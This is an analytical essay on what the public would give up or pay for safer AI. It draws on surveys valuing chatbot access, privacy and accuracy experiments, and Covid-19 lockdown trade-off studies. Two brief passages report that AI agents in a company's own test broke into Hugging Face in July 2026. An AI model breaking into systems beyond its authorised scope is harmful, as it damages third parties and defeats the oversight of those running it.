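The researchers calculated the mean as the area under the refusal curve, which shows the share of people who would refuse each sum from $0 to $500. Stopping at $500 lowers the mean, because 12% refused even that much and some of them might have wanted thousands. But the fitted curve puts refusals at $500 closer to 18%, which raises the mean. It is unclear which error is larger.

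| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value of one month's access | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Mean value of one month's access | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Adult users, aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Value to all users per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The mean rose by 27%, while the median more than tripled. The median is less reliable because the share of users who accept rises slowly as the offer increases, so a small change in the answers can shift it a lot. If five percentage points more users had accepted an offer of around $11, the 2026 median would have been about $7. The paper also gives two figures for the 2025 median, $3.39 in its table and $2.27 in part of the text. A smaller survey in late 2024 put the median at only $0.52, so it is fairly clear that the median has risen, though the size of the rise is uncertain.

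These choices were hypothetical, so nobody received money or lost access to a chatbot. The answers could therefore overstate or understate how much people value the tools. Someone who relies on ChatGPT can refuse $500 to make a point without giving up real money, or accept $10 knowing they won't have to get through 30 days of work without it.

### A one-month suspension

If the government suspended every public chatbot for a month, 115 million users would lose access worth $14.4 billion, at $124.50 per user. The table uses the fitted curve to estimate how many of them would consider a given payment enough.

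| Payment to each user | Share who would accept | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 27% | 31 million |
| $10 | 49% | 56 million |
| $50 | 65% | 75 million |
| $100 | 71% | 82 million |

Most of the loss would fall on a minority, since the 29% who would refuse $100 account for roughly nine-tenths of the total value on this curve. They are more likely to be frequent users, whose median value was about $37 a month higher than that of otherwise similar infrequent users. People who used AI for work or for technical help such as programming also wanted more to give it up.

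Many other people would lose almost nothing from a suspension. The researchers' estimate of the number of users implies that 44% of adults under 65 did not use generative AI. Adding users who would accept $1 to give it up brings the total to about 59%. A majority could therefore vote for a suspension in a referendum even though it would cost the remaining adults billions of dollars.

Under the survey's offer, people would give up their own access while everyone else kept theirs, whereas a real suspension would apply to everyone. A student may refuse $50 because she would fall behind classmates who still have a chatbot. She might mind much less if they all lost it for the same month. But a suspension would also affect companies and their customers, whose losses were not counted in the survey. A long suspension might cause greater losses per month than a short one, since people can postpone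 a task for four weeks more easily than for a year.

The researchers also did not ask survey respondents what they would want in return for someone else losing access. A father who would give up his own chatbot for $10 might want far more if his daughter had to give up the one she used to get through chemistry. The researchers recorded marital status and household size but left both out of their model of who values AI most, so the results don't show whether families would need more compensation.

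### Why a slower release would cost users less

If future models were released more slowly, people would keep the tools they have and miss only the improvements until the new models came out.

The two Stanford surveys allow a rough estimate of the difference between a freeze on improvements and a suspension of access. If companies had stopped improving their chatbots in July 2025, and the average value of access had stayed at $98 a month, the average user would have been missing $26.50 a month by March 2026. That is about a fifth of what she would have lost that month in a suspension. If the gap had grown steadily, she would have lost around $106 over the eight months of the freeze, compared with nearly $900 in a suspension of the same length.

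Even $106 is probably too high, because some of the increase may have come from people finding new uses for AI, or from a change in who was using it, rather than from better models. People would also probably put a lower price on a model that does not exist yet, because giving it up would mean missing a gain rather than losing something they already have.

But the cost of a freeze grows faster than its length. If the gap kept widening at the same pace, a 16-month freeze would cost four times as much as an eight-month one, because users would fall twice as far behind and wait twice as long for the improvements. The median user would also notice the missing improvements more than these averages suggest. The value she placed on a chatbot rose from $3.39 to $11.48 a month between the surveys, so by March a freeze would have cost her only about $8 a month, but that was most of what a chatbot was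 worth to her.

The low cost of waiting helps to explain why most daily users in Just Capital's survey supported pausing or slowing development.

Slower development would also hurt people who never use a chatbot, such as patients waiting for a new drug. Brynjolfsson and colleagues left changes in the rate of scientific discovery out of their calculation, so their figures don't measure these losses.

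Taking chatbots away from the public would not necessarily prevent the most serious dangers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a company's own test, so suspending public access would not have stopped them. Suspending access would do more to prevent misuse, such as a terrorist asking a chatbot for instructions.

### What people would pay for a more private chatbot

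Researchers have also asked what people would pay for AI that protects them better, though the protection is usually privacy. In a choice experiment in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), 1,999 American users of AI assistants were shown six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and could choose one plan or neither from each pair. The monthly price and the company's handling of conversations varied at random.

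| Feature of the plan | Value per month |
|---|---|
| No human reviews the conversations | $11.20 |
| No sponsored content in the answers | $6.46 |
| The company does not train its models on the conversations | $2.97 |

Raising a plan's price by $1 lowered the chance that people chose it by about one percentage point, while promising no human review raised that chance by 11.6 points. The promise was therefore worth roughly $11. It was worth $15.24 for sensitive tasks and $9.45 for other tasks. Zou, who works at the company Profound, excluded choices in which people rejected both plans, so these values describe people who would take one of the plans.

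More than 80% of the same people were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. They may not have been exaggerating their concern, since about 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed, and people are unlikely to pay to stop something they don't know is happening. This suggests that concern about AI leads to spending only when people know what they are buying.

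### Bids with real money

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) had 610 people online bid money they could otherwise keep, so their answers weren't hypothetical. Participants earned coins worth two cents each. They could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins, or give an AI system some personal data and get a basket worth 35. If they used the AI, their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would charge them 30 coins more.

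They then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would rule out a leak in a second round. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under this rule, people do best to bid exactly what the label is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain.

People who had used the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins (about 35 cents) for the label, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6. The label could raise anyone's expected earnings by at most 15 coins, because they could always turn the AI down and take the standard basket. In the groups who knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, the expected loss was 9 coins, but the AI users bid 17.3.

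Most of the extra money people bid for safe AI seems to have been for certainty, whatever the danger was. A third of the participants faced no leak, only a lottery that could raise their price by the same amount, and they bid about as much to escape it. The average bids were also close to 15, the middle of the permitted range, where people often end up when they are unsure what to answer. The bids are therefore weak evidence that people will overpay for safe AI.

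Participants who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins, while those who lost the lottery did not. An actual AI incident might likewise make people willing to pay more, at least for a while.

People were less willing to use the AI when they didn't know the exact odds of a data leak. When the chance was a known 30%, about half used the AI whether they faced a leak or a lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% of those facing the lottery used the AI, compared with 42% of those who might leak data about their preferences and 34% of those who might leak their age, gender and income. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so surveys that state an exact figure could understate how cautious people would be. However, the lottery put only 60 cents at risk, so these results may not apply to a catastrophe that could kill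 everyone.

### What accuracy was worth to hospital patients

Accuracy is more closely related to safety than privacy is, because wrong answers from a medical chatbot can harm its users. For *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (2025), Wang, Min and colleagues asked 957 female patients at a hospital in Hebei, China, to choose between hypothetical chatbots that cost up to 20 yuan a month.

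| Improvement | Value per month in yuan | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Very practical rather than very impractical information | 11.45 | $1.62 |
| 100% rather than 60% accurate | 9.92 | $1.40 |
| Very easy rather than harder to understand | 9.57 | $1.35 |
| No collection of background information | 0.84 | $0.12 |

The women valued perfect accuracy slightly less than practical advice. They would pay 5.92 yuan to raise a chatbot's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but only 6.72 yuan to raise it from 60% to 90%. The first ten points were therefore worth more to them than the next twenty, although each ten points would spare a user the same number of wrong answers. This looks like the scope insensitivity that is a problem in surveys of fatal risks.

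The value the Chinese patients placed on not having background information collected could be due to chance. It is much smaller than the $11.20 that Zou's respondents placed on keeping humans out of their conversations, but the studies differ in many ways. About three-quarters of the Chinese patients had a monthly household income of 1,001 to 5,000 yuan per person, so 10 yuan meant more to many of them than $1.40 would to most Americans. The survey also began in December 2022, when few people had much experience with such chatbots. Collecting "background information" also sounds less threatening than letting a stranger read about one's symptoms.

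A larger American experiment could show whether people would pay more for an AI assistant from a public institution than for one from a private company. In *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, Lee and Yang (2025) registered a plan to give about 5,000 adults ten choices each between assistants that differ in provider, performance, conditions of access and monthly fee. The registration contains no results, and safety is not among the listed features.

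All of these products would protect the person who buys them. None of the researchers asked parents what they would pay for a safer chatbot for their children, even though polls about children and AI suggest that many parents would want one.

### Payment for a lower risk of catastrophe

There appears to be no published survey on whether the public would accept a tax, a price rise or a loss of income to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. Researchers have asked such questions about other dangers, such as climate change and pesticides.

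Polls have asked about similar trade-offs without naming a sum of money. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports on a February 2026 survey of 1,741 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. The voters generally chose rules over speed, even if the United States might lose its lead in AI. Losing that lead could eventually affect their incomes, but it would not be a monthly expense.

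Economists have used models to estimate how much avoiding such risks is worth. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove an immediate 10% risk of extinction, assuming log utility. By Jones's method, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Real households would probably pay far less, since few Americans in the AP-NORC climate poll supported even a $100 monthly fee.

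The Stanford figures can show how much added safety would make up for losing a month's access to AI tools. If a life is valued at $10 million, the $124.50 that this access is worth to the average user equals a cut of about 1 in 80,000 in her own risk of death. For the median user, who wants $11.48, a cut of about 1 in 870,000 would be enough.

Children lower the threshold further. Suppose a single mother of two loses access worth $124.50, and safety is valued at the middle of Hammitt and Haninger's ranges, $8 million for her and $13.5 million for each child. If she considered only herself, a restriction would have to cut her risk of death by 1 in 64,000 to justify the loss. If it protected all three equally, a cut of 1 in 280,000 for each of them would be enough, provided the children did not lose tools they needed.

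## Restrictions people accepted during Covid-19

In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools, shops and restaurants and asked people to stay at home, partly to protect others. People surveyed about these restrictions were living under them, so they knew far better what they would be giving up than people polled about slowing AI do. Some researchers could also compare what people said they would do with what they later reported doing.

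### Trading infections for an earlier reopening

Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson (2020), in *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact*, ran a choice experiment with 5,953 American adults between 8 and 20 May 2020. Each person compared ten pairs of scenarios, which differed in four ways:

- when non-essential businesses such as hair salons and gyms would reopen (May, July or October)
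- what share of Americans would have caught the virus by the end of the year (2% to 20%)
- how long the economy would take to recover (two, three or five years)
- what share of households would be below the poverty line (16%, 20% or 25%, compared with 13% in 2018).

None of these features was a price, so the researchers used infections as the currency:

acceptable rise in infections = weight of the benefit ÷ weight of one percentage point of infections

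Suppose recovering a year sooner adds 0.8 to a scenario's appeal, and each extra percentage point of infections subtracts 0.05. People with these preferences would accept up to 16 percentage points more infections (0.8 ÷ 0.05) for the faster recovery.

The researchers also grouped respondents who made similar choices, since an average would have hidden sharp disagreements. The table shows how many extra percentage points of infections each of the four groups would accept for three benefits.

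| Group | Share | Reopening in May, not July | Recovery in two years, not three | Four points fewer households in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-minimisers | 36% | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Waiters | 26% | None, as they preferred to wait | Little interest | 6 |
| Recovery-supporters | 25% | Little interest | 16 | 4 to 5 |
| Openers | 13% | About 25 | 6 | 4 to 5 |

The openers' 25 points is an extrapolation, because no scenario had more than 20% of Americans infected.

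The first two groups, 62% of the sample, either refused almost any increase in infections or wanted businesses to stay closed for longer. Among people who picked a side in the American polls on AI, a larger majority, 70% to 90%, chose caution. The dangers and questions differ, and the Covid-19 scenarios also spelled out what people would have to give up for caution.

The recovery-supporters look very tolerant of risk if we convert infections into deaths. If one infected person in 200 died, an infection rate 16 percentage points higher would give the average American an extra 1 in 1,250 risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding that risk is worth $8,000 per person, more than twice each person's share of the country's loss of nearly 4% of GDP. But the scenarios gave infection rates, not death rates. Reed and colleagues also point out that some people may have accepted a high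 national infection rate because they planned to isolate themselves. Nobody could avoid an AI catastrophe by isolating themselves, so people might accept less risk from AI.

People who supported a long closure were more likely than others to have low incomes, to be non-white and to earn a salary. Salaried workers, unlike gym owners, could expect to be paid while gyms were closed. People with low incomes may also have had little money to spend at the closed businesses. Support for a long closure therefore doesn't show that these people would accept an equally long restriction that cost them their wages.

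Democrats and Republicans made similar trade-offs. The model placed 44% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans among the risk-minimisers, compared with 27% of independents. The researchers suggest that the parties disagreed about restrictions mainly because they expected the restrictions to have different effects, rather than because they valued health and the economy differently. The same could be true of AI. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think that AI is developing too fast, but the gap might shrink if everyone had to assume the same danger and the same lead over China.

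### Two experiments that put personal income at stake

Reed and colleagues described losses to the economy, whereas *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports an experiment in Portugal involving losses to people's own income. The 2,191 responses concerned the first six months of 2021, and the worst possibility was 250 Covid-19 deaths a day. The paper estimates how many deaths a day a policy would have to prevent for people to accept each loss.

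| Loss | Deaths avoided per day |
|---|---|
| Strict lockdown rather than mild restrictions | 24 |
| 30% of students fall behind rather than 10% | 25 |
| Own income falls by 30% rather than 10% | 47 |
| 45% of the population at risk of poverty rather than 25% | 101 |

Preventing 47 deaths a day for six months would save about 8,500 people, or roughly one in 1,200 of Portugal's population. If the loss of income lasted for the same six months, people were saying they would give up a tenth of a year's income. This values a life at about 120 years of income, close to the 118 years of American GDP per head in the $10 million figure. So people may say they would make sacrifices against a familiar danger that are about as large as the economists' method implies. But nobody had to pay, and most of the lives saved would have been other people's.

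Respondents also wanted a policy to prevent about twice as many deaths if it put another 20% of the population at risk of poverty as if it took another 20% of their own income. They seem to have cared a great deal about who else a restriction would hurt.

In the Netherlands, *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) also included personal income. The study described each way of ending the lockdown by its effects, without saying whether schools, for example, would reopen, so people's feelings about a particular measure didn't affect their answers.

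### How to run the same experiment on AI

A researcher could adapt the American design to AI with four features:

- how long governments slow the development of powerful AI (not at all, two years or five years)
- the chance that AI kills most people within 20 years (1% to 10%)
- how much later new medical treatments arrive
- how much income the respondent's household loses each month.

People's choices would show how long a delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. Suppose each extra year of delay made people four percentage points less likely to choose a scenario, and each extra percentage point of catastrophic risk made them eight points less likely to choose it. They would then accept two years of delay to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point.

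In *Stay-at-home orders and the willingness to stay home during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Li, Long and colleagues (2021) measured how many weeks of a new stay-at-home order people in California, Georgia and Illinois would accept to prevent the spread of Covid-19.

Sorting respondents into groups would be as useful in surveys about AI as it was in surveys about Covid-19. If respondents were willing to wait two years on average, nearly everyone might accept two years, or half might accept four and half none. A government could probably maintain a two-year slowdown in the first case but would face determined opposition in the second.

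Testing concern for loved ones would require a separate experiment about a danger that threatens one person at a time, such as a medical chatbot that gives harmful advice. The researcher could tell a third of the sample that a costly safety rule protects them, a third that it protects their child and a third that it protects their parent. The answers would show whether people accept a higher cost for someone they love than for themselves, but not how much they value preventing a catastrophe.

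AI would still be harder to describe than Covid-19. By May 2020, Americans had spent weeks under restrictions and had seen what the virus did. Few people have a clear idea of what a five-year AI slowdown would involve, or can easily tell a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 2% chance.

### Messages about "you", "your family" and "your community"

Researchers also used the pandemic to test whether people make sacrifices for themselves or for others. In *Don't get it or don't spread it*, Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) showed Americans a text and a flier that described the virus as a threat to "you", to "your community" or to both. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how firmly they intended to take precautions such as washing their hands and staying at home.

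Among 1,930 people who saw one of the three messages on 14 and 16 March 2020, intentions averaged 82.5 after the message about the community and 79.9 after the message about the reader. The difference, 0.16 standard deviations, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Adding "you" to the message about the community did not make it more effective.

The advantage had disappeared by the second half of April, when the researchers repeated the test on 3,985 people with updated messages and a new list of precautions. All three messages raised intentions by 3.0 to 3.6 points, and the difference between "you" and "your community" was close to zero. The researchers suggest that attitudes may have changed as the virus spread. The changes to the messages or the list of precautions could also explain the result.

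In *The effect of messaging and gender on intentions*, Capraro and Barcelo (2020) tested messages about the virus on 2,459 Americans on 28 April and 4 May. They told people that the virus was a threat to "you", "your family", "your community" or the country, or showed them a neutral text with no warning. They measured how strongly people intended to wear a face covering.

Only "your community" raised intentions clearly above those of people who read the neutral text, by 0.4 points on a scale of about ten. It also did slightly better than "your family", though that difference could be due to chance. Even the 0.4-point result is weak evidence, because five texts allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a result this strong could easily turn up by chance in one of them. The messages had no detectable effect on whether people intended to keep their distance from others.

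In two other experiments, messages about protecting family worked better than those about protecting the wider community, but not better than those about protecting oneself. Banker and Park (2020), in *Evaluating prosocial COVID-19 messaging frames*, placed advertisements on Facebook on 21 and 22 March and counted how many of 25,580 American users clicked through to official health advice. Falco and Zaccagni (2021), in *Promoting social distancing in a pandemic*, sent Danes reminders to stay at home, then asked whether they planned to go out the next day and, in a follow-up survey, whether they had gone out the day before.

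| Experiment and outcome | Yourself | Family or loved ones | Community or other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker and Park: clicked on the advertisement | 4.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Falco and Zaccagni: rise in those planning to stay home | 4.4 points | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Falco and Zaccagni: rise in those who said they stayed home | 2.9 points | 2.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Capraro and Barcelo: rise in intention to wear a mask | No clear rise | No clear rise | 0.4 points |

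Chance could explain all the Danish differences in behaviour, and the difference in intentions for "other people".

A Japanese replication of Jordan and colleagues' experiment also tested a message about the family. It raised intentions, but no more than messages about the reader or other people did. *Motivations, barriers, and communication recommendations for promoting face coverings* reports an American survey of 448 people, in which 64% endorsed a mask message about keeping loved ones safe and 65% endorsed one about saving their own life.

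People may have cared more about their families than about themselves even though these results don't show it. A woman who lives with her elderly father protects him by avoiding infection herself, so the message "protect yourself" may already make her think of him. People had also heard for weeks that they could infect their relatives, so one more reminder may have had little effect.

The nearly equal results for "you" and "your family" fit Hammitt and Haninger's pesticide survey, in which people were willing to pay much more for a child's safety than for their own, but little or no more for another adult's. Covid-19 mainly killed older people, so a message about the family would have made many readers think of a parent or grandparent. A test using a danger that mainly threatened children might have had a different result.

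### What people said and what they did

The Danish study is the most useful check on stated intentions because it surveyed the same people twice. Statistics Denmark invited a representative sample of 29,756 residents, and the main analysis covers the 5,310 who answered both surveys. The study ran from 25 March to 7 April 2020, at the peak of the first wave. Denmark had closed its borders and non-essential businesses but did not legally require anyone to stay at home.

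Of the people who planned to stay at home the next day, 42% went out. Among those who received no reminder, 9.5% planned to stay at home and 14.6% later said they had, so some who had planned to go out must have stayed in. Even a short walk counted as going out, and people may have kept well away from others while they were outside.

The reminders about "you" and "your loved ones" each increased the share who planned to stay at home from 9.5% to about 14%. Falco and Zaccagni found no significant effect on what people did, and they conclude that behaviour did not change as much as intentions. But their results are too imprecise to show this. The margin of error for the "your loved ones" reminder runs from a fall of about 1.5 percentage points to a rise of nearly 6, so behaviour could have changed as much as intentions, or not at all.

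A reminder warning people that they could infect their loved ones may have worked on those in poor health. It increased the share of them who said they had stayed at home by 17 points, from 20%. However, only about 60 people in poor health saw each version of the reminder, and the researchers compared many versions, so the result needs to be replicated. People in poor health were also in more danger themselves, and may have been thinking about how their own illness would affect their families.

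Love can also make people less careful. In *Motivations and Barriers for the Use of Face Coverings*, 34 residents of North Carolina discussed masks in focus groups in July 2020. Their most common reason for wearing one was to protect or respect other people, but they often took it off around family, friends and colleagues. Following the restrictions meant giving up some closeness, and someone may wear a mask for a stranger in a shop but hug her mother without one, although her mother matters more to her.

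### How long people cooperated, and what helped

A slowdown in AI could last for years, so it matters whether people keep accepting a restriction after their initial alarm has passed. The Danish study covered only two weeks. A Japanese experiment, *Effective but fragile*, surveyed people four times between late April and early August 2020 and repeatedly showed them messages, such as one about protecting "people close to you". According to Jordan and colleagues, who reviewed the results, the messages had weaker and shorter-lived effects on what people said they had done than on what they intended to do, and for some behaviours the effects were negative. The analysis included only people who answered all four surveys, and they may have been unusually conscientious.

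This suggests that campaigners should not rely on repeating an emotional message. People who stopped responding to reminders may still have followed the rules out of habit or because the law required it.

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, surveyed 480,000 people in 15 countries and found that people were clearly willing to trade civil liberties for better public health. This willingness was greater among people who were more exposed to health risks, though less so in disadvantaged groups, and it changed over the course of the pandemic. If support for AI restrictions follows the same pattern, it could rise after a serious incident and fall again in a year without one.

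In *Experimental evidence that changing beliefs about mask efficacy and social norms*, 3,100 Americans and 2,659 Italians read about situations in which more or fewer people wore masks. In both countries, people were more willing to wear a mask when more of the others did, even though someone surrounded by masks is already safer and has less need of her own. Telling people that masks protect others also made Americans more willing to wear one, but not Italians. Telling them that masks protect the wearer had no effect in either country.

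Bokemper, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Testing persuasive messaging to encourage COVID-19 risk reduction*, reached a similar result by testing ten messages on Americans in the summer of 2020 and retesting the best two on a nationally representative sample. One said that everyone needed to act to protect one another, and the other described ignoring social distancing as reckless rather than brave. An appeal to shared effort might likewise win more support for AI rules than an appeal to fear.

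Legal requirements probably had a larger effect than any of the messages. Capraro and Barcelo found that intentions to wear a mask were about 1.8 points higher among men and 1.3 among women in counties where masks were compulsory, compared with 0.4 points for the best message. Part of this difference may have existed before the rules, since counties with worse outbreaks or more cautious residents were probably more likely to introduce them.

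Trust in the government and payment for lost wages could also have affected how long people cooperated. Neither the Danish nor the Japanese experiment varied these factors, so they cannot show how much either mattered. Many of the Americans who were willing to wait were salaried, which suggests that protecting people's income makes a long restriction easier to accept, but salaried people may have differed from hourly workers in other ways.

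### How an AI slowdown would differ

During the pandemic, people could see the danger because hospitals filled up and many knew someone who had died. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the Hugging Face break-in harmed computer systems rather than people. The success of an AI slowdown would also be harder to recognise. When infections fell after a lockdown, people had some reason to think it had worked, but a decade without an AI catastrophe would look the same whether a slowdown had prevented one or the danger had never existed. Support for a slowdown could therefore fade more quickly than support for Covid restrictions.

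Governments presented the Covid-19 restrictions as temporary, and many people hoped that a vaccine would end them. The temporary ban in the AI Policy Institute's poll would last until research proved that more powerful AI was safe, which could take two years or 30. People who gave up seeing their friends for a spring might not accept a restriction with no known end date.

Each person's caution also directly protected the people they lived with. A man who avoided a crowded bar made his wife safer that week, even if nobody else in the city stayed away. Giving up his chatbot would not protect her from an AI catastrophe. He could only join millions of other voters in supporting rules for AI companies. That weakens the personal motive, but a slowdown would be easier to enforce, because a government would have to check a small number of companies rather than ask every household to change how it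 lives.

An AI slowdown could also demand much less of most people than a lockdown did, since waiting for better AI tools is a smaller loss than going without school, work and visits to relatives. But if a slowdown delayed new treatments, the old and the ill would lose the most. In 2020, young and healthy people accepted restrictions largely to protect those groups.
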